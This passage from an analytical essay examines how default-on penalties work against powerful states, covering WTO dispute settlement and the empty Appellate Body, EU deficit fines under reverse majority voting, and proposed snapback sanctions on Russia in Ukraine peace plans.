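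Retaliation is capped at the harm done. Clair Wilcox, who chaired the negotiations leading to the GATT, wrote in 1949 that the drafters saw retaliation as a way to restore the balance of a bargain, though he predicted that it would work as a penalty. The cap makes the clause easier for a powerful state to sign, because the most it can lose is access worth about as much as the access it denies. The cap also discourages the losing state from retaliating in turn. But a rich state can accept the penalty and keep the offending measure, as the EU did over beef.

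The penalty turns exporters in the losing country against the protected industry. A government that shields steelmakers hears mostly from steelmakers until orange growers and textile mills face higher duties abroad. The winning country can target exporters with political influence and, by publishing its list early, get them to lobby before it raises any duty. This pressure depends on the size of the winning country's market, and Antigua's was too small to exert much.

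These conditions held for disputes about money and regulation. In December 2022, panels ruled against steel and aluminium tariffs that the United States had justified on national security grounds. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to judge its security and that it would not remove the tariffs. A capped trade penalty had never been tested on a government that thought its security was at stake, and by then the United States could block such a penalty.

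### How the United States stopped the appeals

Reverse consensus covers only some of the decisions that the system needs.

| Decision | Rule | Effect of one member's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a panel, on the second request | Reverse consensus | None |
| Adopt a panel report, if nobody appeals | Reverse consensus | None |
| Adopt an Appellate Body report | Reverse consensus | None |
| Authorise retaliation | Reverse consensus | None |
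| Appoint Appellate Body members | Ordinary consensus | Blocks the appointment |

The United States blocked the reappointment of one Appellate Body member in 2016. Since 2017 it has blocked every replacement, according to *The Multi-party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*. Members serve four-year terms, and each appeal needs three members. Two terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one member, whose term ended a year later.

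Because the Appellate Body is empty, a losing party can block a ruling indefinitely by appealing it. Under the WTO's dispute rules, once a party appeals, WTO members may not consider the panel report until the appeal is complete. Without an adopted ruling, the time to comply never starts and the winner can never ask to retaliate. Diplomats call this an appeal "into the void". Vetoes over the experts who monitored UN sanctions on Iran had a milder effect, because those sanctions formally remained in force.

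The United States has used the gap itself. It put extra tariffs of 7.5 to 25 per cent on about $370 billion of Chinese imports in 2018 and 2019, according to Do Hyun-jung's report in the Korean newspaper *Herald Business* (2026). A WTO panel ruled against the tariffs in September 2020, but the United States appealed and kept them, including under President Biden. China had already responded with its own tariffs, without WTO permission or a cap set by arbitrators. Other governments that lost cases have used the same kind of appeal, including Indonesia's after the EU won a case over Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. The WTO's legal director told reporters that there had been 25 such appeals by September 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

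The drafters could have prevented this by letting the Director-General appoint Appellate Body members, as they did for panellists and arbitrators when the parties disagree. They could also have let a panel report take effect if an appeal ran out of time.

### The American case against the Appellate Body

The American complaints have support in the text of the rules. An appeal may "in no case" take longer than 90 days, but the Appellate Body often took longer. Its members have four-year terms, but those whose terms had ended went on to finish their cases under a rule the Appellate Body had written for itself. Rulings may not "add to or diminish" the rights and obligations of WTO members. American officials argue that the Appellate Body's rulings did so, especially by restricting duties against dumped or subsidised imports, and that it treated its past rulings as binding precedent. In October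 2026 the United States listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

Reverse consensus made these complaints hard to settle in any other way. Under GATT, a state that thought a panel had misread the treaty could block the report. After 1995 it could reject an appeal ruling only with the winner's agreement, which no winner would give. WTO members can adopt their own interpretation of the treaties, but they have never used that power to correct the Appellate Body. The Community's 1988 worry was therefore reasonable, because the 1995 design, in removing the veto over penalties, also removed the only easy check on the people who interpreted the rules.

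Other members answer that the United States has never said what reform would satisfy it. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that restated the 90-day limit, restricted service beyond the end of a term and denied that rulings create precedent. The United States rejected it, although it met most of the American procedural objections. Those objections deserved an answer, but they don't explain the rejection. Do notes that the blockage also leaves Washington free to raise tariffs. In January 2026 the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that the United States had often had to change its laws to follow decisions made in Geneva, which is an objection to losing cases as well as to procedure.

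### The interim arrangement and the position in 2026

Other members have rebuilt the appeal stage among themselves. WTO rules let any two members settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree, and the ordinary provisions on compliance and retaliation then apply to the award. In 2020 a group including the EU and China promised in advance to use such arbitration for appeals between them. Zhou reported the launch of this Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) in *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system*. A member of the group that loses to another can still appeal, but arbitrators are now available to hear the case, so the default-on penalty is available again.

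By March 2026 the MPIA had 61 members, counting the EU and its 27 states separately, and had decided two appeals (EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants, including Japan, Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom. When Vietnam joined in 2025, the group accounted for 59.5 per cent of world trade (Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement*). The WTO's Director-General argues that the two appeals understate the MPIA's value, because members have also promised not to appeal into the void in disputes with each other. Neither the United States nor India has joined, so the arrangement does not restore the penalty against the state that caused the blockage.

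Since 2021, an EU law has allowed the bloc to retaliate when it wins before a panel and the loser appeals to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body without accepting arbitration. The United States would regard these retaliatory duties as unauthorised, and no arbitrator would have set the amount, so they would carry more risk of a trade war than duties authorised by the WTO.

Governments still bring cases. The Director-General counted 22 new disputes in the two years to March 2026. Members adopted five panel reports without an appeal in that time, and the parties resolved eight other disputes themselves. Some losing governments evidently value the rules enough to comply when they could have escaped by appealing. These are probably the easier cases, since a government determined to keep a measure can appeal.

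On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO begin filling the Appellate Body's seats, and the United States refused again. At the same meeting Brazil asked for a panel on American tariffs of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods. The United States objected, but under the rules its objection can delay the panel only until Brazil's next request. If Brazil then wins, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and keep the tariffs.

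In 2022 ministers agreed to hold talks aimed at a fully working system by 2024, but the talks missed that deadline (WTO Plurilaterals, *The MPIA*). Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years. In October 2026 members discussed making panel reports final, which would bring back the default-on penalty without an appeals body. It would also leave losing members without the protection against a panel's legal mistakes that they received in 1995 in exchange for giving up their veto. Any such change to the rules needs consensus, so the United States can block it too.

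## European Union fines for excessive deficits

The European Union uses a weaker form of the WTO's reversed vote to enforce its budget rules. Under rules adopted in 2011, a fine that the European Commission recommends against a euro-area government for its deficit takes effect unless a large majority of the other euro-area governments rejects it. No single government can veto such a fine, so the case cannot show whether a default-on penalty binds a state with a veto, but it does bear on whether political influence can protect a state without one. No euro-area state has yet paid a fine for its deficit.

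### From a deficit to a fine

The EU treaties set limits of 3 per cent of GDP for a government's yearly deficit and 60 per cent for its debt, though a higher debt is acceptable if it is falling fast enough. A state over the limits can face an "excessive deficit procedure". For a euro-area state it has six steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reports on the state and may propose opening a procedure.
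2. The finance ministers of the other euro-area states decide whether the deficit is excessive. If so, they set a deadline for correcting it.
3. If the Commission thinks the state has done too little, it asks the ministers to find that it has taken "no effective action".
4. Within 20 days of that finding, the Commission must recommend a fine. It may recommend reducing or cancelling the fine if the economic circumstances are exceptional or the state makes a reasoned request.
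5. The recommendation takes effect unless the ministers reject it within ten days.
6. If the state still does not act, the ministers can give it formal notice and later impose further fines.

Only the vote on the first fine is default-on by law. The excessive deficit procedure also applies to EU members outside the euro, but the only penalty they can face is the loss of EU funds.

### France and Germany, 2003

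Before 2011, every stage of the procedure needed a majority in favour. Germany and France both ran deficits above 3 per cent of GDP in 2002, and the Commission declared Germany's deficit excessive in January 2003 and France's in May, according to *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*. That autumn the Commission asked ministers to give both countries formal notice, which was then the last stage before sanctions.

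The twelve states that used the euro at the time shared 70 votes, weighted roughly by size. Germany, France and Italy had ten each. The accused state could not vote in its own case, so a notice needed two-thirds of the remaining 60 votes, or 40, and states with 21 votes could block it. In Germany's case, France and Italy had 20 between them and needed only one more state, however small. France and Germany could vote on each other's notices, so each had almost half the votes needed to block the other's.

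On 25 November 2003 neither notice got the majority it needed. The ministers instead passed a weaker text, which Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France* describes. In it, they welcomed the two governments' promise to bring their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP in 2005 and suspended the procedures. The Commission then sued the Council.

In *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), the EU's highest court annulled the suspension because ministers could not use a way out that the treaty did not provide. It would not hear the complaint about the missing notices because the vote had not reached a majority, so there was no decision to annul. Daniel Gros, a Brussels economist, told the American broadcaster VOA that on fines "it is the council that has the last word", meaning the ministers.

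King (2004) reported in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* that, the day after the ruling, the Commission agreed to make no new recommendations until the autumn. In December the Commission concluded that neither country needed further steps, and in 2005 governments loosened the rules.

### The reversed vote of 2011

The debt crisis that began in Greece persuaded governments to make the fines harder to block. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (2011) introduced "reverse qualified majority voting", under which the Commission's recommendation stands unless a qualified majority of euro-area ministers votes against it. The state facing the fine has no vote, and a qualified majority needs 72 per cent of the other states, representing at least 65 per cent of those other states' combined population. The euro area now has 21 members, so blocking a fine takes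 at least 15 of the other 20.

If France were the target, Germany, Italy and Spain would have about 66 per cent of the remaining population. That would meet the population test, but they would still need twelve more states to vote the fine down. Any six states could keep the fine in place by abstaining.

The finding of "no effective action" is easier to block because it needs an ordinary qualified majority, which is 55 per cent of the other states with 65 per cent of their population. Germany and Italy have more than 35 per cent of the population outside France, so with any third state they could block a finding against France.

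| Decision | Rule | States needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to Germany, 2003 | 40 of 60 weighted votes in favour | Three, such as France, Italy and Luxembourg |
| Finding against France, 2026 | 11 of 20 states in favour, with 65% of population | Three, such as Germany, Italy and Malta |
| Fine on France after that finding, 2026 | Stands unless rejected | Fifteen, with 65% of population |

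Governments tried to close this gap in 2012 with a separate treaty, the Fiscal Compact. Euro-area states promised to support the Commission's recommendations against a state with an excessive deficit unless a qualified majority of them opposed them. The promise commits governments to vote a certain way, but it does not oblige the Commission to recommend anything.

### Spain and Portugal, 2016

The ministers first applied the new rule to a deficit fine in 2016. On 12 July they found that neither Spain nor Portugal had taken effective action. The evidence against Spain was strong. The Council of the EU (2016), the body in which the ministers vote, noted that Spain had missed its 2015 deficit target and had relaxed its budget policy that year.

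The finding obliged the Commission to propose a fine of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. Both governments asked it to cancel the fines, and on 27 July it recommended doing so. The European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016) cites the difficult economic environment, the two countries' reforms and their promises to comply as reasons.

The ministers had to decide whether to overturn a recommendation of zero fines. Under the new voting rule, a government that wanted to punish Spain needed at least 12 others to agree with it. The deadline passed at midnight on 8 August without a qualified majority against the recommendation, so the zero fines took effect automatically, as The Portugal News reported. The legal act, *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350*, is still titled "on imposing a fine on Portugal".

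Reverse voting thus favours whatever the Commission recommends, including leniency. Governments designed it to stop large states from protecting one another, but in its first use on a deficit fine, it made it harder for governments that wanted a fine to block leniency towards one large state and one small one.

### France since 2009

Ministers opened a second procedure against France in 2009, during the financial crisis, and gave it until 2012 to correct its deficit. They later extended the deadline to 2013, then to 2015, and in March 2015, more than three years after the reform, to 2017. The Commission judged that the evidence did not show a failure to act, so it never asked for the finding that would have led to a fine. In 2016 an interviewer asked the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, why it had given France so much leeway. He answered, "because it is France". Ministers closed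 the procedure in 2018.

France's current procedure began in July 2024, with a deadline of 2029. Boursorama's *Réduction du déficit* reported that in November 2025 the Commission found the French draft budget in line with its recommendations and forecast that the deficit would fall from 5.5 per cent of GDP to 4.9 per cent in 2026. A year later, Journal du Net's *La Commission européenne demande à la France d'assainir ses finances publiques* reported new forecasts of 5.5 per cent for 2026 and 5.4 per cent for 2027, so the deficit had hardly moved.

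The Commission nevertheless left the procedure "in abeyance" that month, along with those against seven other countries, The Brussels Times reported in *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027*. It could do so because, since a 2024 reform, it has judged a state mainly on how fast its public spending grows, after certain adjustments. A government can therefore stay close to its spending path while weak economic growth keeps its deficit high. In spring 2026 the Commission expected French spending to grow by 1.4 per cent instead of the agreed 1.2, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. That is a small overrun, and the European Commission's *2026 Spring Semester Package* (2026) concluded that France had taken effective action.

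### The trigger that nobody pulled

In 2003 the ministers refused to take the action the Commission proposed. After the 2011 reform they could hardly refuse a fine, but the Commission did not propose one above zero. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) acknowledges that, despite the reversed vote, the Commission "had refrained from proposing financial sanctions". A state's expected penalty therefore stayed near zero, because it had little reason to expect the Commission to recommend a fine.

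The reversed vote may even have made the Commission more cautious. Under the old rule, it could recommend a harsh measure knowing that ministers would share the responsibility or refuse. Under the new rule, it would take most of the blame for fining an elected government billions of euros. National governments nominate the Commission's members, and it needs their cooperation on everything else. It also has to judge whether a government's effort was good enough, and the government can always dispute that judgment.

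The same 2011 law also created fines for false statistics, and their use supports this explanation. The Commission opened an investigation into Spanish data in July 2014, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. Ministers fined Spain €18.93 million in 2015 over misreported figures from the Valencia region, and fined Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over data from Salzburg. These fines are default-off, because ministers must vote to impose them. There are only two cases, but they suggest that a modest sum and a factual standard did more than the reversed vote to make a fine usable.

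### The case for holding back

A fine adds to the deficit it is meant to punish. In 2016 about a fifth of Spain's workforce was unemployed, and a €2 billion fine would have meant more government borrowing or deeper cuts. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner responsible, called a rigid approach "counterproductive and punitive", according to EU Reporter. Later events are consistent with his view. Portugal's deficit fell to about 2 per cent of GDP that year, and its excessive deficit procedure ended in 2017. Spain's ended in 2019, which left no EU country in the procedure, compared with 24 in 2011.

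Defenders of this flexibility conclude that the procedure works without fines. In its draft of the 2024 reform, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission calls the procedure "effective in influencing fiscal policy", but it is judging its own procedure. An economic recovery and very low interest rates also reduced deficits after 2013, so the fall in the number of procedures does not show how much the procedure itself contributed. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission is more guarded about a related process, its yearly review of draft budgets. It reports that governments made only limited corrections when it wrote to them, though they took the rules into account when preparing their drafts.

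Italy is a clearer example of market pressure. In late 2018 its government planned a deficit of 2.4 per cent of GDP for 2019. Italy's borrowing costs rose, the Commission rejected the budget and threatened an excessive deficit procedure, and in December the government cut the target to 2.04 per cent. Investors and the Commission applied pressure at the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Market pressure has so far had less effect in France. The gap between French borrowing costs and those of other European countries widened sharply in 2026, but Valdis Dombrovskis, now the commissioner for the economy, said that France still borrowed without difficulty.

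The defence is convincing for Portugal, which corrected its deficit within months. It is weaker for France, which spent nine years in one procedure and entered a new one six years after that ended.

### Smaller fines, and Bulgaria

The Commission's own remedy was to make the fines small enough to use. According to the European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure*, the 2024 reform lowered the fine for states that ignore a formal notice to at most 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months. The fine that comes earlier in the procedure, for a finding of no effective action, was set in the 2011 law and stayed at 0.2 per cent. In 2025 the Commission proposed to reduce it too, and Agence Europe's *Agreement between European Parliament and EU Council on reform* reports that Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the reduction. The ceiling is now 0.02 per cent, which for France would be roughly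 €600 million instead of €6 billion.

If ministers approve a fine against Bulgaria, which joined the euro in January 2026, it will be the first for breaking the EU's fiscal rules, UA.News notes in *European Commission threatens Bulgaria with €23m fine*. Ministers opened a procedure against Bulgaria on 10 July and told it to limit spending growth to 4.2 per cent that year. By November the Commission expected spending to grow by 10.7 per cent and asked ministers to find that Bulgaria had taken no effective action. They are due to vote on that finding on 11 December. The Commission then has 20 days to recommend a fine, according to Fakti's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria*, although some reports describe the December vote as being on the fine itself. The fine would be about €25 million.

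Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, called the proposed fine unfair because, he said, other countries with excessive deficits are failing to reduce them at all. He also said that the old fines were so large that nobody ever imposed them, and that the new one is financially "symbolic" but damages the country's reputation (The Sofia Globe, *PM Radev says EC's proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit is unfair*, 2026). A comparison with France initially appears to support him. Bulgaria's forecast deficit for 2026 is 5 per cent of GDP, below France's 5.5, and its debt is 33 per cent, while France's is on course to exceed 123 per cent by 2028.

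On the standard the Commission now uses, however, Bulgaria and France differ widely. Bulgaria overshot its spending limit by 6.5 percentage points, whereas the Commission forecast in the spring that France would overshoot by 0.2. Romania and Slovakia also had their procedures left in abeyance, so smaller states can be spared too. Germany is a less clear case, because its deficit is above 3 per cent but it avoided a procedure through a clause that excuses extra defence spending of up to 1.5 per cent of GDP, according to UNN's *The EU threatened Germany and France with sanctions over excessive budget deficits*. Other governments can use that clause too, though few can afford to borrow as much under it.

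A fine on Bulgaria would show that the Commission is willing to start the penalty process against a small economy for a large and measurable breach. France would be a harder test, because the Commission would first have to ask for the finding, and three other states could then block it.

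## Russia: could a permanent member accept snapback against itself?

Russia can veto UN Security Council sanctions against itself, so the Council has never imposed any on it over Ukraine. Under the EU's budget rules, by contrast, a government accused of a breach cannot vote on its own case. The United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and other governments have sanctioned Russia under their own laws. Several peace proposals made since November 2025 would lift these sanctions and reimpose them if Russia attacks again. The proposals are the closest thing so far to a snapback against a permanent member, but Russia has signed none of them.

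### What the peace proposals say

President Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff drafted the first proposal after consulting the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev. Axios' *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan* (2025) gives the text. Under point 10, if Russia invades Ukraine, a "decisive coordinated military response" follows and "all global sanctions will be reinstated". Russia would also lose recognition of the territory it had gained and every other benefit of the deal. Under point 27, which covers other breaches, a Peace Council headed by Trump would monitor the agreement, and violators would face sanctions. The wording suggests a default-on penalty for an invasion and a default-off one for everything else.

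The plan does not say who decides whether Russia has invaded. The Peace Council or the US–Russian working group that point 15 sets up to "ensure compliance" might decide, but neither has a voting rule. If the working group needed both sides to agree, Russia could block a finding against itself. An invasion can also be harder to establish than it was in 2022. In early 2014 Russia denied that the unmarked soldiers taking over Crimea were its own, and President Putin did not admit it until April.

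The phrase "all global sanctions" is equally vague. The United States can restore only its own measures, and it wrote the plan without the other governments that would have to restore theirs. *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the plan gives tasks to NATO, "Europe" and the World Bank, which would still have to agree to them.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom answered with their own 28 points. According to CSIS, they kept the sanctions clause but replaced the working group with a taskforce of the United States, Ukraine, Russia and the Europeans to "promote and enforce" the agreement, so Russia would still have a seat. Censor.NET's *Europe proposes 24-point alternative peace plan to end Russia's war against Ukraine* describes a separate European plan under which governments could ease sanctions gradually once peace was stable,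 and the sanctions would return automatically if the agreement was violated. That trigger is much broader than an invasion, and the clause as described there does not specify whose violation counts.

In December 2025 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, presented a revised 20-point plan that kept the provision that all global sanctions would return if Russia invaded. The leaders of Ukraine, the United States, Europe and Russia would sign it, according to Reporter.gr's *Νέο σχέδιο 20 σημείων για την Ουκρανία*.

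The idea came back in autumn 2026. In October, American and European negotiators were preparing a package that would settle how and when sanctions end, according to NV's *U.S. and Europe draft new four-point Ukraine peace plan* (2026). In November an American official told The Washington Post, as NV reported, that governments could keep sanctions ready to return immediately after a breach. Later that month Post columnist David Ignatius described a more specific version, citing one unnamed source. Accounts of his column differ on the trigger. In UA.News' *Putin agreed to security guarantees for Ukraine based on the NATO model* (2026) and Fakti.bg's *Putin Accepts Security Guarantees for Ukraine, but Not NATO Troops*, sanctions return if Russia begins massing troops for a new invasion, but in Antena 3's *WaPo* they return after a new offensive.

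| Proposal | What brings sanctions back | Who would oversee compliance |
|---|---|---|
| US plan, November 2025 | Russia invades Ukraine | US–Russian working group; Trump's Peace Council |
| European 28 points, November 2025 | Russia invades Ukraine | Taskforce that includes Russia |
| European 24 points, November 2025 | Any violation of the agreement | US-led monitors |
| Revised 20 points, December 2025 | Russia invades Ukraine | Trump's Peace Council |
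| Idea reported in November 2026 | Russia masses troops, or attacks | Under discussion |

The choice between these triggers affects when sanctions start. On 17 December 2021, with Russian troops massing on Ukraine's borders, Moscow published its demands to the United States and NATO, and it invaded just over two months later (Averre 2026, *Putin's Ukraine peace plan*). A clause triggered by massing troops could have imposed sanctions in those weeks, while Russia could still change its mind. But sanctions already in force can no longer serve as a threat, which is the reason the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, gave in January 2022 for not imposing them early. A massing trigger would also need a definition that separates an invasion force from an exercise, such as a number of soldiers within a set distance of the border.

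### Russia's response and the state of the talks

In November 2025, Putin said the American plan could "form the basis for a final peaceful settlement", according to Chatham House's *Trump pressures Ukraine to accept peace deal* (2025). CSIS called this far short of a commitment. Still, the version he was discussing included the sanctions clause, so he apparently did not see the clause as a reason to reject the plan outright.

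Russian officials have objected more to other parts of the proposals. In early 2026 a report described a Western plan for a military response within three days of a ceasefire violation. Andrei Kartapolov, chair of the defence committee in Russia's lower house, said Russia would not accept the plan, according to Pravda.ru's *West Threatens Military Response if Russia Violates Ceasefire Under New Ukraine Plan*. In November 2026 deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov rejected any "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine. He wanted Kyiv to promise to stay out of the alliance before anyone discussed guarantees, Antena 3 reports. Putin told American envoys that month that the only acceptable line was Russia's "state border", which Moscow claims includes Ukrainian land its army has not captured.

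Moscow wants sanctions relief. In October 2026 it asked Washington to lift sanctions in exchange for a halt to strikes on energy infrastructure, according to Ukrainian and American sources cited in Meduza's *The Kyiv Independent* (2026). None of these statements shows whether Moscow would accept the return of sanctions after a breach.

No agreed text existed in early December 2026. Washington still hoped to share its ideas with Russia "very soon", according to Vivdych's *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow* (2026). On 4 December Jared Kushner, Witkoff's fellow envoy, announced progress on security guarantees after meeting Ukrainian and European officials, according to Sputnik's *Kushner Says Discussed With Ukraine, Europe Engagements With Russia, Conflict Settlement* (2026).

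### A specimen resolution

These proposals would restore national sanctions without needing a Security Council vote. Council sanctions would reach further, because they would also bind China, India and other countries that do not apply the Western ones. Russia also has some interest in involving the Council. In 2015 it drafted the resolution that endorsed the Minsk ceasefire deal for eastern Ukraine, though that resolution contained no penalty. In June 2025 Russia asked for a binding resolution to approve any final peace treaty.

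Suppose such a resolution included this paragraph:

*Acting under Article 41, the Council imposes the measures in the annex on Russia and suspends them. The suspension ends ten days after the Secretary-General reports that Russian forces have attacked across the ceasefire line, unless the Council decides otherwise.*

The Council can adopt this resolution only if Russia votes in favour or abstains. If Russia later attacks and the Secretary-General reports it, nobody has to propose sanctions and Russia has nothing to veto. The United States, France or the United Kingdom could veto any resolution to stop the sanctions, as in the Iran case. After ten days, every UN member would have to apply the annex.

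As soon as the sanctions took effect, Russia could veto any new measure, such as adding companies it had set up to evade them. It could also obstruct the sanctions committee and veto the renewal of an expert panel, as it has done over Iran.

Drafters could prevent some of this in the original text. They could put a full list of banned goods and named companies in the annex, let the Secretary-General appoint the experts and add names, and give the experts a mandate with no end date. Russia could then remove these provisions only by winning a vote that other permanent members could veto. But each provision would give Russia another reason to veto the resolution at the start.

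### Whether the Council may hand over the trigger

The specimen would let the Secretary-General do something that normally requires a Council decision. Galbraith defends this kind of delegation by comparing it with larger ones. In 1990 the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" against Iraq, and in 1992 it left the deployment of troops in Somalia to the Secretary-General's discretion. A state with permission to use force can exceed it in ways nobody expected. The United States, for example, relied on the 1990 resolution to justify its invasion of Iraq in 2003. Because someone who holds a trigger can only pull it, Galbraith concludes that the Council's power to delegate a trigger should be at least as wide as its power to delegate the use of force.

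She requires that the resolution protect against arbitrary use, and the specimen does well on this test. The Secretary-General has legal duties to the UN and fairly good reasons to act properly, and whether an attack has crossed a known line is a question of fact. A clause that let the United States alone restore sanctions because it "believed" that Russia had broken the deal would be much weaker.

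Galbraith adds that drafters can trade one protection for another. She suggests that a clause with wide discretion for the Secretary-General and a one-week delay might be as likely to take effect as one that requires the agreement of two permanent members, a specific standard and a two-month delay. The first might also seem more legitimate. Requiring two permanent members would give Russia little protection, because the United States and the United Kingdom could meet that requirement together.

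The legal scholar Dan Sarooshi objects that some decisions are too central to delegate. In his view, the Charter's founders intended each permanent member to be able to veto a finding that a threat to peace exists or has ended. Galbraith replies that deciding when a threat has ended is the more modest power, since it "can only end extraordinary action and not create it". She adds that Sarooshi's view fits poorly with practice, because the American-led UN command concluded the Korean armistice without further Council approval.

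Her reply is less convincing here than it would be for a trigger that ends sanctions, because this trigger would bring UN sanctions against Russia into force for the first time. Resolution 2231 on Iran at least revived measures that the Council had once applied. The specimen addresses this objection by having the Council impose the measures and then suspend them, so that the Secretary-General only ends the suspension. When it adopted the resolution, the Council would also have to find that a threat to peace exists. It could describe the threat as "the situation in Ukraine", without blaming anyone, which might make Russia less likely to veto the resolution.

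The specimen clause is probably lawful. The Charter lets the Council bind every UN member and makes no exception for a permanent member that has allowed a resolution to pass. The clause also does not amend the veto, as Sievers and Daws argued about the Iran snapback, because Russia can still veto the resolution that contains it. But no court has clear authority to settle the question in advance. After an attack, Russia would say that the Secretary-General's report was false or made in bad faith, and its partners could use that claim to justify continuing to trade with it.

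### Why Russia may vote on its own case

The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from votes on sanctions under Chapter VII. If the requirement covered sanctions too, the Council could punish Russia by an ordinary vote and would have much less need for a snapback.

The great powers chose this limit deliberately. In 1944 the American, British and Soviet governments could not agree whether a permanent member should vote on its own disputes. At Yalta in February 1945 they accepted an American compromise. A party to a dispute would abstain while the Council tried to settle it peacefully, but each permanent member would keep its veto over enforcement, even against itself. Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, mostly allows the Council to investigate and recommend, so a great power risks little by abstaining. Sanctions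 are binding, and the great powers would not let others impose them on one of their own.

The duty to abstain is weak even where it applies. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, eleven Council members voted for a draft resolution deploring the invasion. Its sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII, so it was arguably a Chapter VI decision on which Russia had to abstain. Russia voted against it, and the Russian ambassador, who held the Council's presidency that month, announced that the draft had failed. Norway's delegate said that Russia should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter, but the veto stood. Extending the duty to sanctions would require amending the Charter, which Russia could block.

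### What could make Russia sign

Russia's strongest incentive to accept snapback is immediate relief. The American plan of November 2025 offered Russia a staged lifting of sanctions, a return to the G8 group of leading economies, and a long-term economic agreement with the United States. In October 2026 Washington again offered extensive relief, according to NV's *Witkoff peace blueprint trades Ukrainian territory and NATO bid for Nord Stream* (2026). A snapback that restores only the old sanctions would leave Russia little worse off than having no deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relief is worth 10 a year to Russia and that Russia attacks again after four years. Even if every sanction returns at once, Russia is 40 better off than if it had refused the deal.

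By the same calculation, the penalty is limited. If Russia attacked, it would lose only the relief it still expected to receive, and it could spend the years before an attack stockpiling parts and moving money out of reach. Relief in the form of investment would deter more, because Russia would stand to lose something it could not easily move. Under the American plan, part of Russia's frozen assets would go into a joint US–Russian fund to create "a strong incentive not to return to conflict".

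Reciprocal clauses might also help. The Iran snapback could penalize only Iran, whereas the American plan also includes penalties for Ukraine. Ukraine would lose its security guarantee if it invaded Russia, or if it launched a missile at Moscow or St Petersburg "without cause". The source quoted in Antena 3 calls "symmetry" the key word in the latest talks. But the missile clause is easy to abuse, since Russia could claim or stage a strike to free itself from a Western response. The Europeans deleted the clause in their reply. A better reciprocal clause would release Russia from specified duties if Western governments failed to deliver the promised relief. That failure would be easier to verify.

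Russia could also ask for some control over the trigger, such as its seat on the proposed taskforce. If the taskforce needed Russia's agreement to find a breach, Russia could block the penalty just as it can veto an ordinary Council resolution. If Russia instead named one of three members of a panel that decided by majority, it could see the evidence and argue its case but could not block a finding alone. That is probably the most control Russia could have without making the clause ineffective.

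Timing may matter as much as the design of the penalty. American envoys have told Moscow that it is unlikely to get better terms later, because Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026 and may demand a tougher policy. One person close to the talks told the Kyiv Independent, in *Trump's envoys warn Russia that time is running out* (2026), that Moscow was playing along with this argument. But Russia's commander in the field may still offer the Kremlin what it wants, and a government that expects to win territory by fighting has less reason to accept any penalty for fighting again.

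### Sanctions that Russia cannot veto

Russia has no vote on sanctions that other states impose under their own laws. Governments that want to threaten it with a snapback can therefore write one into those laws, but then their own rules determine whether the sanctions return.

Most American sanctions on Russia rest on executive orders, which depend on a national emergency declared by the president. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so these sanctions lapse by default. A president can restore them in a day by signing a new order. In 2017 Congress doubted that Trump would keep the sanctions, so it passed a law by 98 votes to two in the Senate and 419 to three in the House. The law requires the president to notify Congress before easing Russian sanctions significantly, and normally gives Congress 30 days to object. But the president can veto the objection, and Congress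 then needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

Congress could also require sanctions to return after an attack. A bill that Senators Lindsey Graham and Richard Blumenthal introduced in April 2025 provided for severe sanctions and tariffs if Russia broke a peace agreement or invaded again. Even this penalty would depend on the president's willingness to act, because he would first have to determine that Russia had done one of these things.

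The EU's main economic sanctions on Russia have the opposite default from snapback. They expire every six months unless all 27 governments renew them, so any one government can end them. In January 2025 Hungary held up the renewal until it received assurances about its energy supply. In December 2025 the EU removed the six-month deadline for its freeze on about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets. It used an emergency clause that requires only a qualified majority, over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia.

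If the EU repealed its sanctions as part of a peace deal, restoring them would again need unanimity, and a single government friendly to Moscow could block it. The EU could instead suspend the sanctions for short periods, as it did with most of its Belarus sanctions for four months from October 2015. If extending the suspension required all 27 governments to agree, any one of them could bring the sanctions back by refusing, much as France could under the Iran snapback. This works only if the underlying sanctions stay in force, so the EU would also have to exempt them from renewal every six months.

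### The American sanctions of 1998

Even a strict default in national law may not last. In 1994 Congress passed the Glenn Amendment, which required the president to impose sanctions on any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers that tested a nuclear device. He could delay them briefly, but the law gave him no general power to waive them.

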